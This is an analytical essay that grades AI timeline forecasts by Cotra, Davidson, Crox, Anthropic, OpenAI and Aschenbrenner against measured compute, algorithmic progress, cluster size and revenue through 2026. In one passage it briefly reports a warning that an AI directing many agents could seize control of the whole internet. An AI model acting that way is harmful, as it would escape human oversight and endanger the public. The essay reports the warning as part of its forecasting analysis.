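The table compares the yearly growth that Cotra's numbers imply with the measured growth. The first column assumes that her rates for price and algorithms already applied between 2020 and 2025. The spending and price figures in the last column come from Epoch AI's trend data, as used in John Crox's 2025 re-run of Davidson's model.

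| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 3.2x | 1.4x | about 2.5x |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Training compute | 4.2x | 1.9x | 3.6x (Astral Codex Ten), 4x to 5x (Crox) |
| Algorithms | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.2x to 1.4x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 5.1x to 5.9x | 2.3x to 2.6x | 10.7x (Astral Codex Ten), about 12x (Crox) |

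Training compute grew partly because developers ran their chips for longer, so price and spending don't fully account for the growth. Cotra left the length of training runs out of her model.

### Two comparisons of forecast and measured growth

Astral Codex Ten puts the forecast at 3.6x a year and the measured rate at 10.7x, while Crox puts them at 2.5x and about 12x.

The measured figures differ mainly because Crox used a higher estimate of growth in training compute. The forecast figures are harder to reconcile. Astral Codex Ten's forecast of 3.6x is also its figure for measured growth in training compute alone, before counting better algorithms. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong column. Crox's 2.5x is the rate in Davidson's model and matches the rate Cotra's numbers imply after 2025.

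As a simplified example, suppose human-level AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the largest model of 2020 used. The years needed to close that gap equal 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor in compute.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | OOMs a year | Years to close the gap | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 30.2 | about 2050 |
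| 3.6x | 0.56 | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| 10.7x | 1.03 | 11.7 | about 2032 |
| 12x | 1.08 | 11.1 | about 2031 |

The 2.5x rate is probably the better summary of Cotra's model over the long run, because it reproduces her median of about 2050 and the 3.6x rate does not. With the same compute requirement, a rate of either 10.7x or 12x gives a date in the early 2030s.

Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's late date mostly to her underestimate of algorithmic progress. That explanation fits 2020 to 2025, when her forecast of training compute held up. But her date also depended on compute growing more slowly after 2025, and correcting that matters about as much as correcting the algorithm rate. Correcting only the algorithm rate, to 3.0x a year, makes effective compute grow 5.6x a year after 2025, so the twelve orders of magnitude take about 16 years. Correcting only the compute rate, to 3.6x a year,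 makes effective compute grow 4.4x to 5.1x a year, so they take 17 to 19 years.

It is too early to fully grade Cotra's forecast that compute growth will slow, and it may prove right. If the largest run cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion in 2025 and spending grows 2.5x a year, it will reach 1% of American GDP, about $300 billion, in 2031 or 2032. Growth of 10.7x a year could therefore last just about long enough to close a gap that was twelve OOMs in 2020. If the gap was fourteen OOMs, the last two would take much longer.

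### Testing the requirement itself

Correcting the growth rates changes the forecast date for reaching a given amount of compute. It doesn't test whether human-level AI needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and almost all the evidence on that so far comes from training runs smaller than that.

Each large run that fails to produce transformative AI is evidence that more compute is needed than that run used. A forecaster can remove the probability below that level and scale up what remains, which is called truncating the distribution. Cotra did this in 2020. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, so she set the probability below 10²³ to zero. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ she removed a gradually shrinking share, because companies would probably have spent much more than $1 million if they had expected it to work. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about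 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

Grok 4 allows a much higher cutoff. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Convert the run to 2020 terms. With algorithms improving 3.0x a year for five years, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is worth 243 times as much, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹.
2. Find the probability below that level. By the method used above for 2030, Cotra's model has developers reaching about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms around 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the probability for 2031 as 10%.
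3. Remove those ten points and divide what remains by 0.9. The probability that the compute affordable in her model by 2050 would be enough falls from 46% to (46 − 10)/90, or 40%. The probability that no anchor is high enough rises from 10% to about 11%.

Every training run so far has failed to produce human-level AI, which moves the median compute requirement up to what used to be the 55th percentile. Cotra's cumulative probability rises about two points a year around 2050, so this five-point shift equals two or three years on her curve, or at most about one order of magnitude of compute. At the measured rate of growth, developers cover an order of magnitude in about a year. The failures should therefore delay the forecast by about a year, while compute growing faster than Cotra assumed brings it forward by almost twenty.

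The cutoff depends heavily on the conversion to 2020 terms. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's training compute converts to only 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and truncating the forecast there removes well under 8% of its probability. Removing ten percentage points is also too much if developers need time to learn how to use a new amount of compute. Cotra defined the requirement as the compute that would be enough for researchers after two to five years of trying, and nobody has had that long with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

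To test a forecast, a training run also has to be the kind the forecast describes. Cotra estimated that a model able to learn a new video game as quickly as a person would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, assuming an hour-long horizon and at least three billion parameters. GPT-4 used that much compute, but OpenAI trained it mainly to predict text, so it did not test her estimate.

No one has tried the brain-sized network that the neural network anchors depend on, either. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train about two trillion parameters. That is roughly the number of synapses in a mouse brain and less than 1% of Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴. Developers can use other ratios, and some networks use only part of their parameters for each token, but neither would easily make up a factor of 150.

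The abilities of current models are therefore some evidence that Cotra's compute requirement is too high. Karnofsky wrote that models 100 to 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 would approach the size of the human brain, and might then learn to do anything a person can do with about a second of thought. Current models are probably far smaller than that, but they already do many tasks that take people hours. If a network the size of a mouse brain can do this, human-level AI may not need one the size of a human brain. But a model could be good at programming tasks that take hours and still lack the efficient learning that Cotra thought was essential.

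Astral Codex Ten instead concludes from the same progress that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out, because METR's time horizons had moved into hours by early 2026. This confuses METR's horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, with Cotra's, the length of the pieces of experience it trains on. The short-horizon anchor is the claim that training on short pieces of experience, at a median of 10³¹ FLOP, would be enough for transformative AI. Nobody has reached 10³¹ FLOP, even in 2020 terms, so nobody has refuted it. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now work for hours, which is, if anything, evidence for the anchor, because it shows skills carrying over from short horizons to long ones. But developers have since added reinforcement learning with longer episodes, so even this evidence is mixed.

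### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach in 2023. It uses scaling laws to put an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI, without relying on comparisons with the brain.

An ideal judge, trying to tell whether a person or a model wrote a text, would read it one token at a time and know exactly how likely each author is to write each token. On average, each token from the model would provide evidence equal to the model's excess loss, which is how far its loss is above the lowest that any model could achieve. The judge would therefore have to read more text to identify a better model. If the judge still cannot tell after a text as long as a scientific paper, the model can write papers as good as those of the people it imitates.

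The number of tokens the judge needs is roughly the natural logarithm of the odds they want, divided by the excess loss. The following numbers are made up for illustration. If the excess loss is 0.1 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, they need 4.6/0.1, or 46 tokens. For the judge to need a full 5,000-token paper, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.0009, which is 109 times lower. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by 30%, that takes about 13 more orders of magnitude of compute.

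People are worse judges than an ideal one. If they need ten times as much text to reach the same confidence, the excess loss has to fall by a factor of only 11, which takes about 6.7 OOMs of compute. A tenfold difference in the judge's skill therefore changes the compute estimate by more than six OOMs, about the distance between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors. The Direct Approach replaces her uncertainty about horizon length with uncertainty about how long the text must be and how good the judge is.

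The result is an upper bound because a model could do scientific work without imitating scientists perfectly. The bound holds only if the scaling law continues far beyond the models that researchers have measured. It also covers only what the text records, so a model that writes a convincing paper about an experiment may not have learned how to run one.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines the bound with forecasts of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate a probability for each year, much as Cotra did. Users can change all four inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the spending forecast starts from the largest reasonable training run of 2023 and applies a yearly growth rate. An error in the growth rates would therefore shift the model's dates, as it did Cotra's.

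The Direct Approach is easier to test at small scale than the brain anchors. A developer can measure a model's loss, predict from it how much text a judge will need to recognise the model's writing, and test the prediction with human judges. Outsiders can do the same with openly available models.

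## Turning a distant date into checks for the next year or two

The median date is about 2050 in Cotra's model and 2043 in Davidson's, so neither forecast comes due for a long time. Anyone who has to act sooner needs to know what should have happened by next year if the forecast is right. To work that out, a forecaster can build a model with intermediate milestones, and a critic can work backwards from a stated date. AI developers have also announced dated goals. All three sources have produced checks that came due in 2025 or 2026, and all can mislead.

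### Davidson's milestones

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tracked progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily automate", weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts if companies would profit from reorganising their work around AI to automate it, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Because the definition covers what AI could do, a task can meet it before anyone loses a job.

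Davidson then estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of these tasks than AI that can do 20%. His best guess was four OOMs, and he thought anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is thin, and Astral Codex Ten calls the reasoning "hand-wavy", giving examples that point in opposite directions. The brains of more and less able people differ by less than one OOM, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 used about two OOMs more compute than GPT-3, and the improvement looked smaller than the step from 20% to 100% of human work, which suggests a large gap.

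He put another two OOMs between 1% and 20%. The model's code fills in the intermediate steps, and the table below shows them using Davidson's figure of 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation. The last column applies the same spacing to the much lower requirement that John Crox used in 2025.

| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute, Davidson | Effective compute, Crox |
|---|---|---|
| First tasks | 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
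| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 20% | 10³² | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁰ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³² |

Davidson converted compute into time using the same three inputs as Cotra: algorithms, the price of compute and spending. If only human investment drives them, effective compute grows by about half an OOM a year and the four-OOM gap takes eight years to close. Adding bottlenecks stretches that to about twelve years. Letting AI do part of the research on chips and algorithms brings it down to about five. When Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges, the median was three years.

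With his best-guess inputs, the model reaches 20% in about 2036 and 100% in about 2040. The 2043 date is the median of the many runs. The model's only earlier milestone is "wake-up", when investors grasp what AI could earn and spending starts to climb much faster. Davidson put it around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten correctly called "way too conservative" in 2023. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic alone had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute by October 2026. This shows that the model underestimated investors, not that it underestimated AI.

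The milestones are also awkward to grade because the code derives every step from two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap. Suppose a reader decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ but leaves the 20% level unchanged. The gap grows from four OOMs to seven, and the code stretches the steps below 20% as well as those above it. The 5% level falls from 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹, and wake-up arrives about two and a half years sooner. In this model, then, early automation that runs ahead of schedule can mean that full automation is further away. Davidson chose the curve's shape partly for flexibility and said he expected the real curve to look different, but anyone who grades the early milestones is relying on that shape.

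### Crox's re-run

Crox made two changes to the model in 2025. He used Epoch AI's measured growth rate for effective compute, about 12x a year against Davidson's 2.5x, which alone moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Since those systems had used roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, he inferred that full automation needs only about 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone moves the date to 2032, and the two together move it to late 2028.

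The result depends heavily on the 2.5% starting share, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. He pointed to a METR evaluation in which AI systems did as well as human researchers who had worked for about four hours. But his version of the curve takes six OOMs to go from 1% to 100%, so a tenfold error in the starting share shifts the result by about three OOMs, or nearly three years at 12x a year. If the true figure for 2024 was 0.25%, most of the gain from this change disappears.

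His headline of "around 2030" is the average of three scenarios, which end in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. The yearly milestones belong to the middle one:

- by the end of 2025, AI can automate 10% or more of AI research tasks;
- by the end of 2026, 20% or more;
- by the end of 2027, 50%, with AI better than people at nearly every cognitive task that takes under a week;
- by the end of 2028, all of them, and the wider economy too.

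Meeting these milestones would therefore be evidence for 2028, not 2030. In the fast scenario, 2025's systems automate more than a third of AI research tasks, and everything is automated by the end of 2026. The slow scenario starts from 1% in 2024 and assumes a wider gap, which gives at most 3% or 4% by the end of 2026.

Nobody outside the companies measures these shares, and people inside them mostly measure something else. One way to compare the two is to convert a share into a speed-up. If AI takes over a fraction *s* of the work and people spend the time they save on the rest, they work 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. A 10% share gives a speed-up of 1.11x, 20% gives 1.25x and 50% gives 2x.

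Redwood Research's analysis of Anthropic's forecast gives two estimates for late 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the analysis, thought AI was speeding up AI research by about 1.1x or less, equivalent to 9% or less. Anthropic employees said Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, equivalent to 17% to 29%. The 10% milestone falls between these estimates, so it was probably about right, though the evidence is one informed guess and one set of staff opinions. Both estimates are too low for the fast scenario.

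The best evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic, which reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August. That would mean the 20% milestone was reached four months early. But by the same measure the share was under 1% in February 2026, when Crox's schedule required more than 10%. A measure that goes from far behind schedule in February to ahead of it in August probably doesn't measure what Crox had in mind. It counts work only once Claude leads it, with people supervising, so it may have left out a lot of partial help. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work.

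Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and found none. This is consistent with the 26% figure, since automating 26% of the work gives a speed-up of only 1.35x. But if AI reaches Crox's 2027 milestone, where it can automate half of the research, and companies use it, the pace should double and stay doubled. Anthropic has already said that it is looking for such a change.

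The wider economy is lagging much further behind AI research than the model allows. Davidson calculates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $67 billion a year. Reaching $500 billion would take seven or eight companies of that size. Revenue understates what customers gain, and it is a poor measure of the tasks that AI could do but nobody has handed over. Still, Crox's schedule depends on the rest of the economy following AI research within a year or two, and revenue so far doesn't show that happening.

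Even a clear pass would leave the final date very uncertain. Davidson's personal median for the time from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks was five years, with a 10% chance of one year or less and a 10% chance of 25 years or more. If AI passed 20% in 2026, his 80% interval for reaching 100% would run from 2027 to 2051. He also expected faster progress if AGI turned out to be easy to build, so reaching 20% a decade early should make the earlier dates in that range more likely.

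### Working back from Anthropic's date

When Anthropic announced its advice to the White House in March 2025, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such a system would match Nobel Prize winners, use a computer as a remote worker does, work on its own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. So a grader can find an expectation, a possibility and a later deadline from the same company in the same month.

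Greenblatt graded the first. He chose one of the abilities he thought powerful AI must have, automating AI research, as the clearest test because AI companies will want it first and their employees will notice. He set the deadline at the middle of 2027, a generous reading of "early". Whether AI can do other jobs would take longer to settle, since AI has to learn the details of each workplace and companies have to adopt it.

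Anyone who wants to prepare needs checks earlier than July 2027, but Anthropic had published almost no interim predictions except one about code. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt judged that the first part had not come true. In June 2026 Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write "most of the code at major AI companies", which is less than he had expected by that March. The prediction was a poor check anyway, because Anthropic's staff reported gains of only 20% to 40% when Claude was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

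Greenblatt therefore derived the missing milestones himself, by shrinking the timeline of *AI 2027*:

1. He placed powerful AI between two of that scenario's stages, the superhuman AI researcher and the superhuman remote worker, which puts it in September 2027 in the scenario.
2. He judged that October 2025 looked like the scenario's June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months from there to powerful AI.
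3. Anthropic's date, which he set at March 2027, left only 17 months. Every later interval therefore had to shrink to about 60% of its length, a pace multiplier of about 1.6 from then on.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI completes more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | two weeks |
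| September 2026 | 5x | many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research | |

Greenblatt himself forecast that December 2026 would look like the March 2026 row, and he gave several reasons for expecting slower progress. METR's time horizons had been growing exponentially for years, and the trend pointed to 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, far short of full automation. He guessed that real engineering tasks inside an AI company are about twice as hard as METR's, so 16 hours on METR's tasks would mean eight inside the company. METR also compares AI with good engineers, but replacing a whole team means beating the best ones at the hardest work. He expected a long tail of awkward skills to delay full automation near the end. Even if AI automated engineering, he thought powerful AI might take another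 one to four years.

Greenblatt answered the objection that AI will break the trend by speeding up its own development. He argued that engineering is only one input, and that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. By that estimate, even a 5x speed-up of engineers would not have doubled the pace, so Anthropic's failure to find a doubled pace does not show that the September milestone was missed.

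He took another objection more seriously. A year and a half before he wrote, AI could barely do software work on its own, and the trend he was extrapolating was young. The objection is that one more year of such progress could automate that work fully, and that curves fitted to a few benchmarks are weak evidence against this.

The result for task length is clearer. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. By Greenblatt's conversion, that is at least a working day inside an AI company. The model therefore met the March milestone about on time, some nine months earlier than Greenblatt had expected. METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours, so they cannot be used to check the later rows.

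OpenAI's September 2026 account of its own research agents bears on those rows and describes no tasks close to "many months" long. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Progress in 2026 was thus faster than Greenblatt forecast and slower than the timeline he built for Anthropic. He had said in advance that, in that case, he would move his own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

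Greenblatt said that if everything in the timeline came true through June 2026, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%, so he treated the whole run of successes as evidence of only less than 3 to 1. Greenblatt, not Anthropic, set the milestones, and they assume smooth progress. A company that expects a late breakthrough could miss all of them without its forecast being wrong. I suspect most forecasters would be tempted to use this excuse, which is a good reason to ask them for interim predictions at the start.

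### Anthropic's statements since then

In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In his June essay he came closer to giving a date, writing that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer". Taken literally, that means between June 2027 and June 2028. The middle of that range is about eleven months later than the middle of "late 2026 or early 2027", the forecast he gave fifteen months earlier. The new forecast is also conditional on the scaling laws holding, so if powerful AI has not appeared by mid-2028, someone can still defend the forecast by arguing that the scaling laws did not hold.

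His September warning is more specific about what AI would do. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that he said an AI able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet could exist within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. A system could have that capability and still fall far short of a Nobel-level biologist, so the outcome will not settle the original forecast either way.

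In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In the filing, it says that its models now contribute to its own research and development, and warns that AI could progress faster than the company can evaluate it. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, AI cannot yet improve itself recursively by building its own successors. thezvi reads the filing as making this step, "closing the loop", the core of the business plan, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic fails at it. Greenblatt's timeline had AI doing virtually all AI research by February 2027. A company four months from that point would probably have written a different filing, though lawyers write risk sections cautiously whatever the engineers believe.

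Amodei's original description includes proving unsolved theorems, and mathematics is the part of the definition where AI has come closest. *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer "dominar o mundo"*, a column in the Brazilian magazine Veja from late November 2026, states that Claude has solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that has been open since 1859. An opinion column is very weak evidence for a proof. If mathematicians confirm one, Anthropic can fairly claim to have met that part of its definition, but the test of running an AI laboratory without people will still be open.

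### OpenAI grades its own goal

Altman's October 2025 goals were only eleven months and two and a half years away, so they didn't need to be turned into nearer-term checks. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It described the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

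Whether OpenAI met the goal depends on how often the system has to succeed, which the definition leaves open. The claim is easy to believe if one task in ten is enough, but doubtful under METR's standard of half of a representative sample, because humans often had to intervene on tasks of under a day. In OpenAI's favour, human interns need help too, and the phrase "under human direction" allows for that. I would say OpenAI met the goal in a loose sense.

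The announcement is weak evidence because OpenAI set the target, worked towards it, held all the data and reported the result itself. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust" of its research programme, so the outcome partly reflects where the company put its effort. Suppose a reader thinks OpenAI had a 95% chance of announcing success if it was on course for an automated researcher in 2028, and a 70% chance if it was not. The announcement then favours "on course" by only 95/70, or about 1.4 to 1. A public admission of failure would have favoured "not on course" by 30/5, or 6 to 1.

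Outsiders cannot do this grading on their own because they cannot see the work. They can ask for a fixed set of research tasks chosen before the deadline, a stated success rate, and a third party to run the test. OpenAI published figures that count against it, which makes the rest of its account more credible. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's agents still rarely do high-level planning.

That gap matters most for March 2028. The main difference between an intern and a researcher is deciding what to work on, and the September result gives little evidence about that ability because the intern goal left those decisions to people. A developer could make most of the expected progress on longer and longer assigned tasks and still not have a researcher.

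The companies' numbers are also hard to compare. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If the two kinds of workday were worth the same, agents would be doing 3.1/4.1, or 76%, of the work, and research would go about four times as fast. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of the work, and the company found no lasting doubling of pace. The two companies may be at different stages, but more probably an agent-workday is worth much less than a human one, since companies give agents a lot of work that nobody would have paid a researcher to do. Davidson avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks and weighting them by their value in 2020. His measure is the right one for grading his forecast, but no developer has published it.

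## Checking Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published the calculation behind his forecast of AGI by 2027, which Amodei and Altman had not done for the dates they announced. He also forecast chips, spending, revenue and electricity use at intervals of a year or two, and by late 2026 outsiders could check most of those forecasts. His most important forecast, that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job, was not due for another year.

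### Three drivers of progress

In Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of the series, Aschenbrenner attributes the improvement from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) to three trends, and expects all of them to continue:

- Compute: the training compute of leading models grows by about half an OOM, or 3.2x, a year.
- Algorithmic efficiency: the compute needed for a given result falls by about half an OOM a year.
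- Unhobbling: developers remove limits that keep a model from using the ability it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step or use tools.

Aschenbrenner estimated that growth in physical compute and algorithmic efficiency together add about one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute a year. He put the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 OOMs and expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five. The first jump had taken models from roughly the ability of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, so he thought a second could bring them to the level of experts.

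His best guess is a little higher than his trends imply, since one OOM a year gives four OOMs over the "four years" he counts after GPT-4. The same rate gives 4.8 OOMs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, and 5.3 if the count starts seven months earlier, in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it.

Aschenbrenner took his rate of algorithmic progress from two studies. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the compute needed to match a given image recognition result fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models up to 2023, with wider error bars. The first rate, in OOMs, is about twice the one Cotra started from. Both come from image recognition, so the choice of task can't fully explain why her figure was too low.

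The measured rate of 3.0x a year given earlier is 0.48 OOM, almost exactly what Aschenbrenner forecast. However, both figures appear to rest on the same Epoch AI research, so the match is only weak confirmation. Published techniques give a rough separate check. Better optimisers (the rules for adjusting parameters), networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, and cleaner training text might together have cut compute needs by a factor of 3.5 to 10 between GPT-4's release and June 2025. Over those 27 months, that is 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year, slightly below his forecast. The true figure could be higher, because companies keep their best methods secret, or lower, because many optimisers that seem to offer large savings are never used in a big training run.

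Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest of the three to quantify. On METR's set of longer tasks, the basic GPT-4 model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and by 2024 a version with better post-training and tools scored nearly 40%. How many OOMs these gains equal depends on the task. An Epoch AI survey found that, on many benchmarks, such techniques typically improved results by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times more compute. In an OpenAI experiment, people rated a small model trained on human feedback about as highly as a model over 100 times larger without that training.

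This makes the forecast hard to grade, because unhobbling is supposed to turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee, and nobody can say how many OOMs of it are still needed. Part of the prediction came true quickly. Aschenbrenner wrote that models could improve enormously if they learned to think for much longer before answering, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, within months. Dubach (2026) points out in a personal blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, that no such product existed when Aschenbrenner made the prediction.

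Aschenbrenner also listed ways he could be wrong, mainly a shortage of training text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, has only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. He guessed that developers would get around this with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

### The compute line

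Raw compute is the easiest driver to check. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, growth of half an OOM a year for three and a half years gives:

2.1 × 10²⁵ × 10^(0.5 × 3.5) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The largest run should therefore have reached 56 times GPT-4's compute by September 2026. The table compares this line with the estimates available.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute | Forecast line | Difference |
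|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.24 OOM below |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 OOM above |
| Largest run by September 2026 | 2026 | unknown | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | unknown |

The Claude estimate is speculative, and Anthropic may not have been trying to build the largest model. Since the forecast is about the frontier, Grok 4 is the better test. It was about five months ahead of the line in July 2025. If the line starts in August 2022 instead, it reaches 6 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, and Grok 4 is slightly below it. Either way, the forecast of raw compute was roughly right through mid-2025.

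If we include algorithmic progress at 3.0x a year, Grok 4 had roughly 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-4. Another OOM a year from there would give about 4.9 OOMs by the end of 2027, close to Aschenbrenner's best guess. But xAI used much of Grok 4's compute for reinforcement learning, and an OOM used that way may not have the same effect as an OOM of pretraining.

Outsiders cannot check the line for 2026, since the leading developers have not published the training compute of their newest models. Estimating it from test scores would not settle the question, because that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it, and Grok 4 is only a factor of 2.4 below the line for September 2026. Such estimates could barely show whether the forecast was exactly right or compute had stopped growing after Grok 4.

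A shortfall would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI chose to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so smaller runs do not necessarily mean that companies have hit a limit.

### Clusters, chips and electricity

The dated checkpoints mostly come from the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. A cluster is a group of chips connected to train one model together. Aschenbrenner measures clusters in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip when he wrote. He counts the cost of building a cluster rather than renting it for one run, so he puts GPT-4's cluster at about $500 million, although renting the chips for a run of that size would cost around $40 million.

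| Checkpoint | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, 2024 | 100,000 H100s, 0.1 GW | 100,000 H100s, about 0.15 GW | Met |
| Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | about 1 million, about 0.9 GW | Met |
| World AI investment, 2024 | about $150 billion | about $250 billion by four companies, for all purposes | Plausible |
| World AI investment, 2026 | about $500 billion | $720 to $740 billion planned by four companies, for all purposes | Very probably met |
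| AI revenue, early 2025 | $10 billion a year | Microsoft $13 billion in January, OpenAI $10 billion in June | Met by Microsoft, a few months late for OpenAI |
| AI revenue of one big tech company, mid-2026 | $100 billion a year | no published figure, probably well below | Missed |
| AI power as a share of US electricity output | 1 to 2% in 2024, 5% in 2026 | no direct measurement | Unsettled |

The 2024 cluster figures largely described what companies were already building. xAI switched on 100,000 H100s in Memphis that July, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000. The released Llama 4 models reportedly used only about 32,000 of them. The sites drew more power than forecast because Aschenbrenner had assumed 1 kW per chip, while cooling and other equipment brought the total to 1.3 to 1.5 kW.

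The 2026 figures were a real forecast, and for a while companies looked likely to miss them. The schedule implied about 300,000 H100s by mid-2025, but the largest training runs companies had acknowledged used 100,000 to 150,000. Companies then caught up. The largest training systems of 2026 have about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, equivalent to about a million H100s, and draw about 0.9 GW. Companies expand their clusters in big steps, so a check between steps can make an accurate forecast look wrong.

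A cluster that size has a peak speed of about 10²¹ FLOP per second. At 30% of peak, it could do the 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the forecast line in about 46 days. So the hardware for such a run exists, whether or not anyone has done one.

Aschenbrenner's next cluster, for 2028, has ten million H100-equivalents and draws 10 GW. He may have underestimated what that much power can do. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* used newer data and found that a data center of the scale expected for about 2028 could train a model about one OOM larger than he estimated. This is probably partly because he assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent throughout, although newer chips do more work per watt.

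Aschenbrenner expected AI chips to use 5 to 10% of the most advanced wafers made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, in 2024 and about 25% in 2026. That implies roughly 14% in 2025. Morgan Stanley estimated that AI processors would take about 688,000 wafers that year, which is 14% of the 4.8 million advanced wafers a year that he assumed TSMC could make. The forecast was therefore on track if his capacity figure was right, but some estimates of capacity are about twice as large, which would put the share at only 6 or 7%.

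Aschenbrenner's electricity forecast is for AI's power use worldwide, expressed as a percentage of US electricity production, so measurements of American data centers alone cannot test it. His 5% forecast for 2026 is an average of about 24 GW. At a rough price of $40 billion per GW for a complete AI site, his investment figures for 2024 to 2026, about $950 billion in total, would buy 24 GW, so the two forecasts are consistent. But money spent in 2026 often pays for sites that open later, so AI probably used less than the equivalent of 5% of US output that year.

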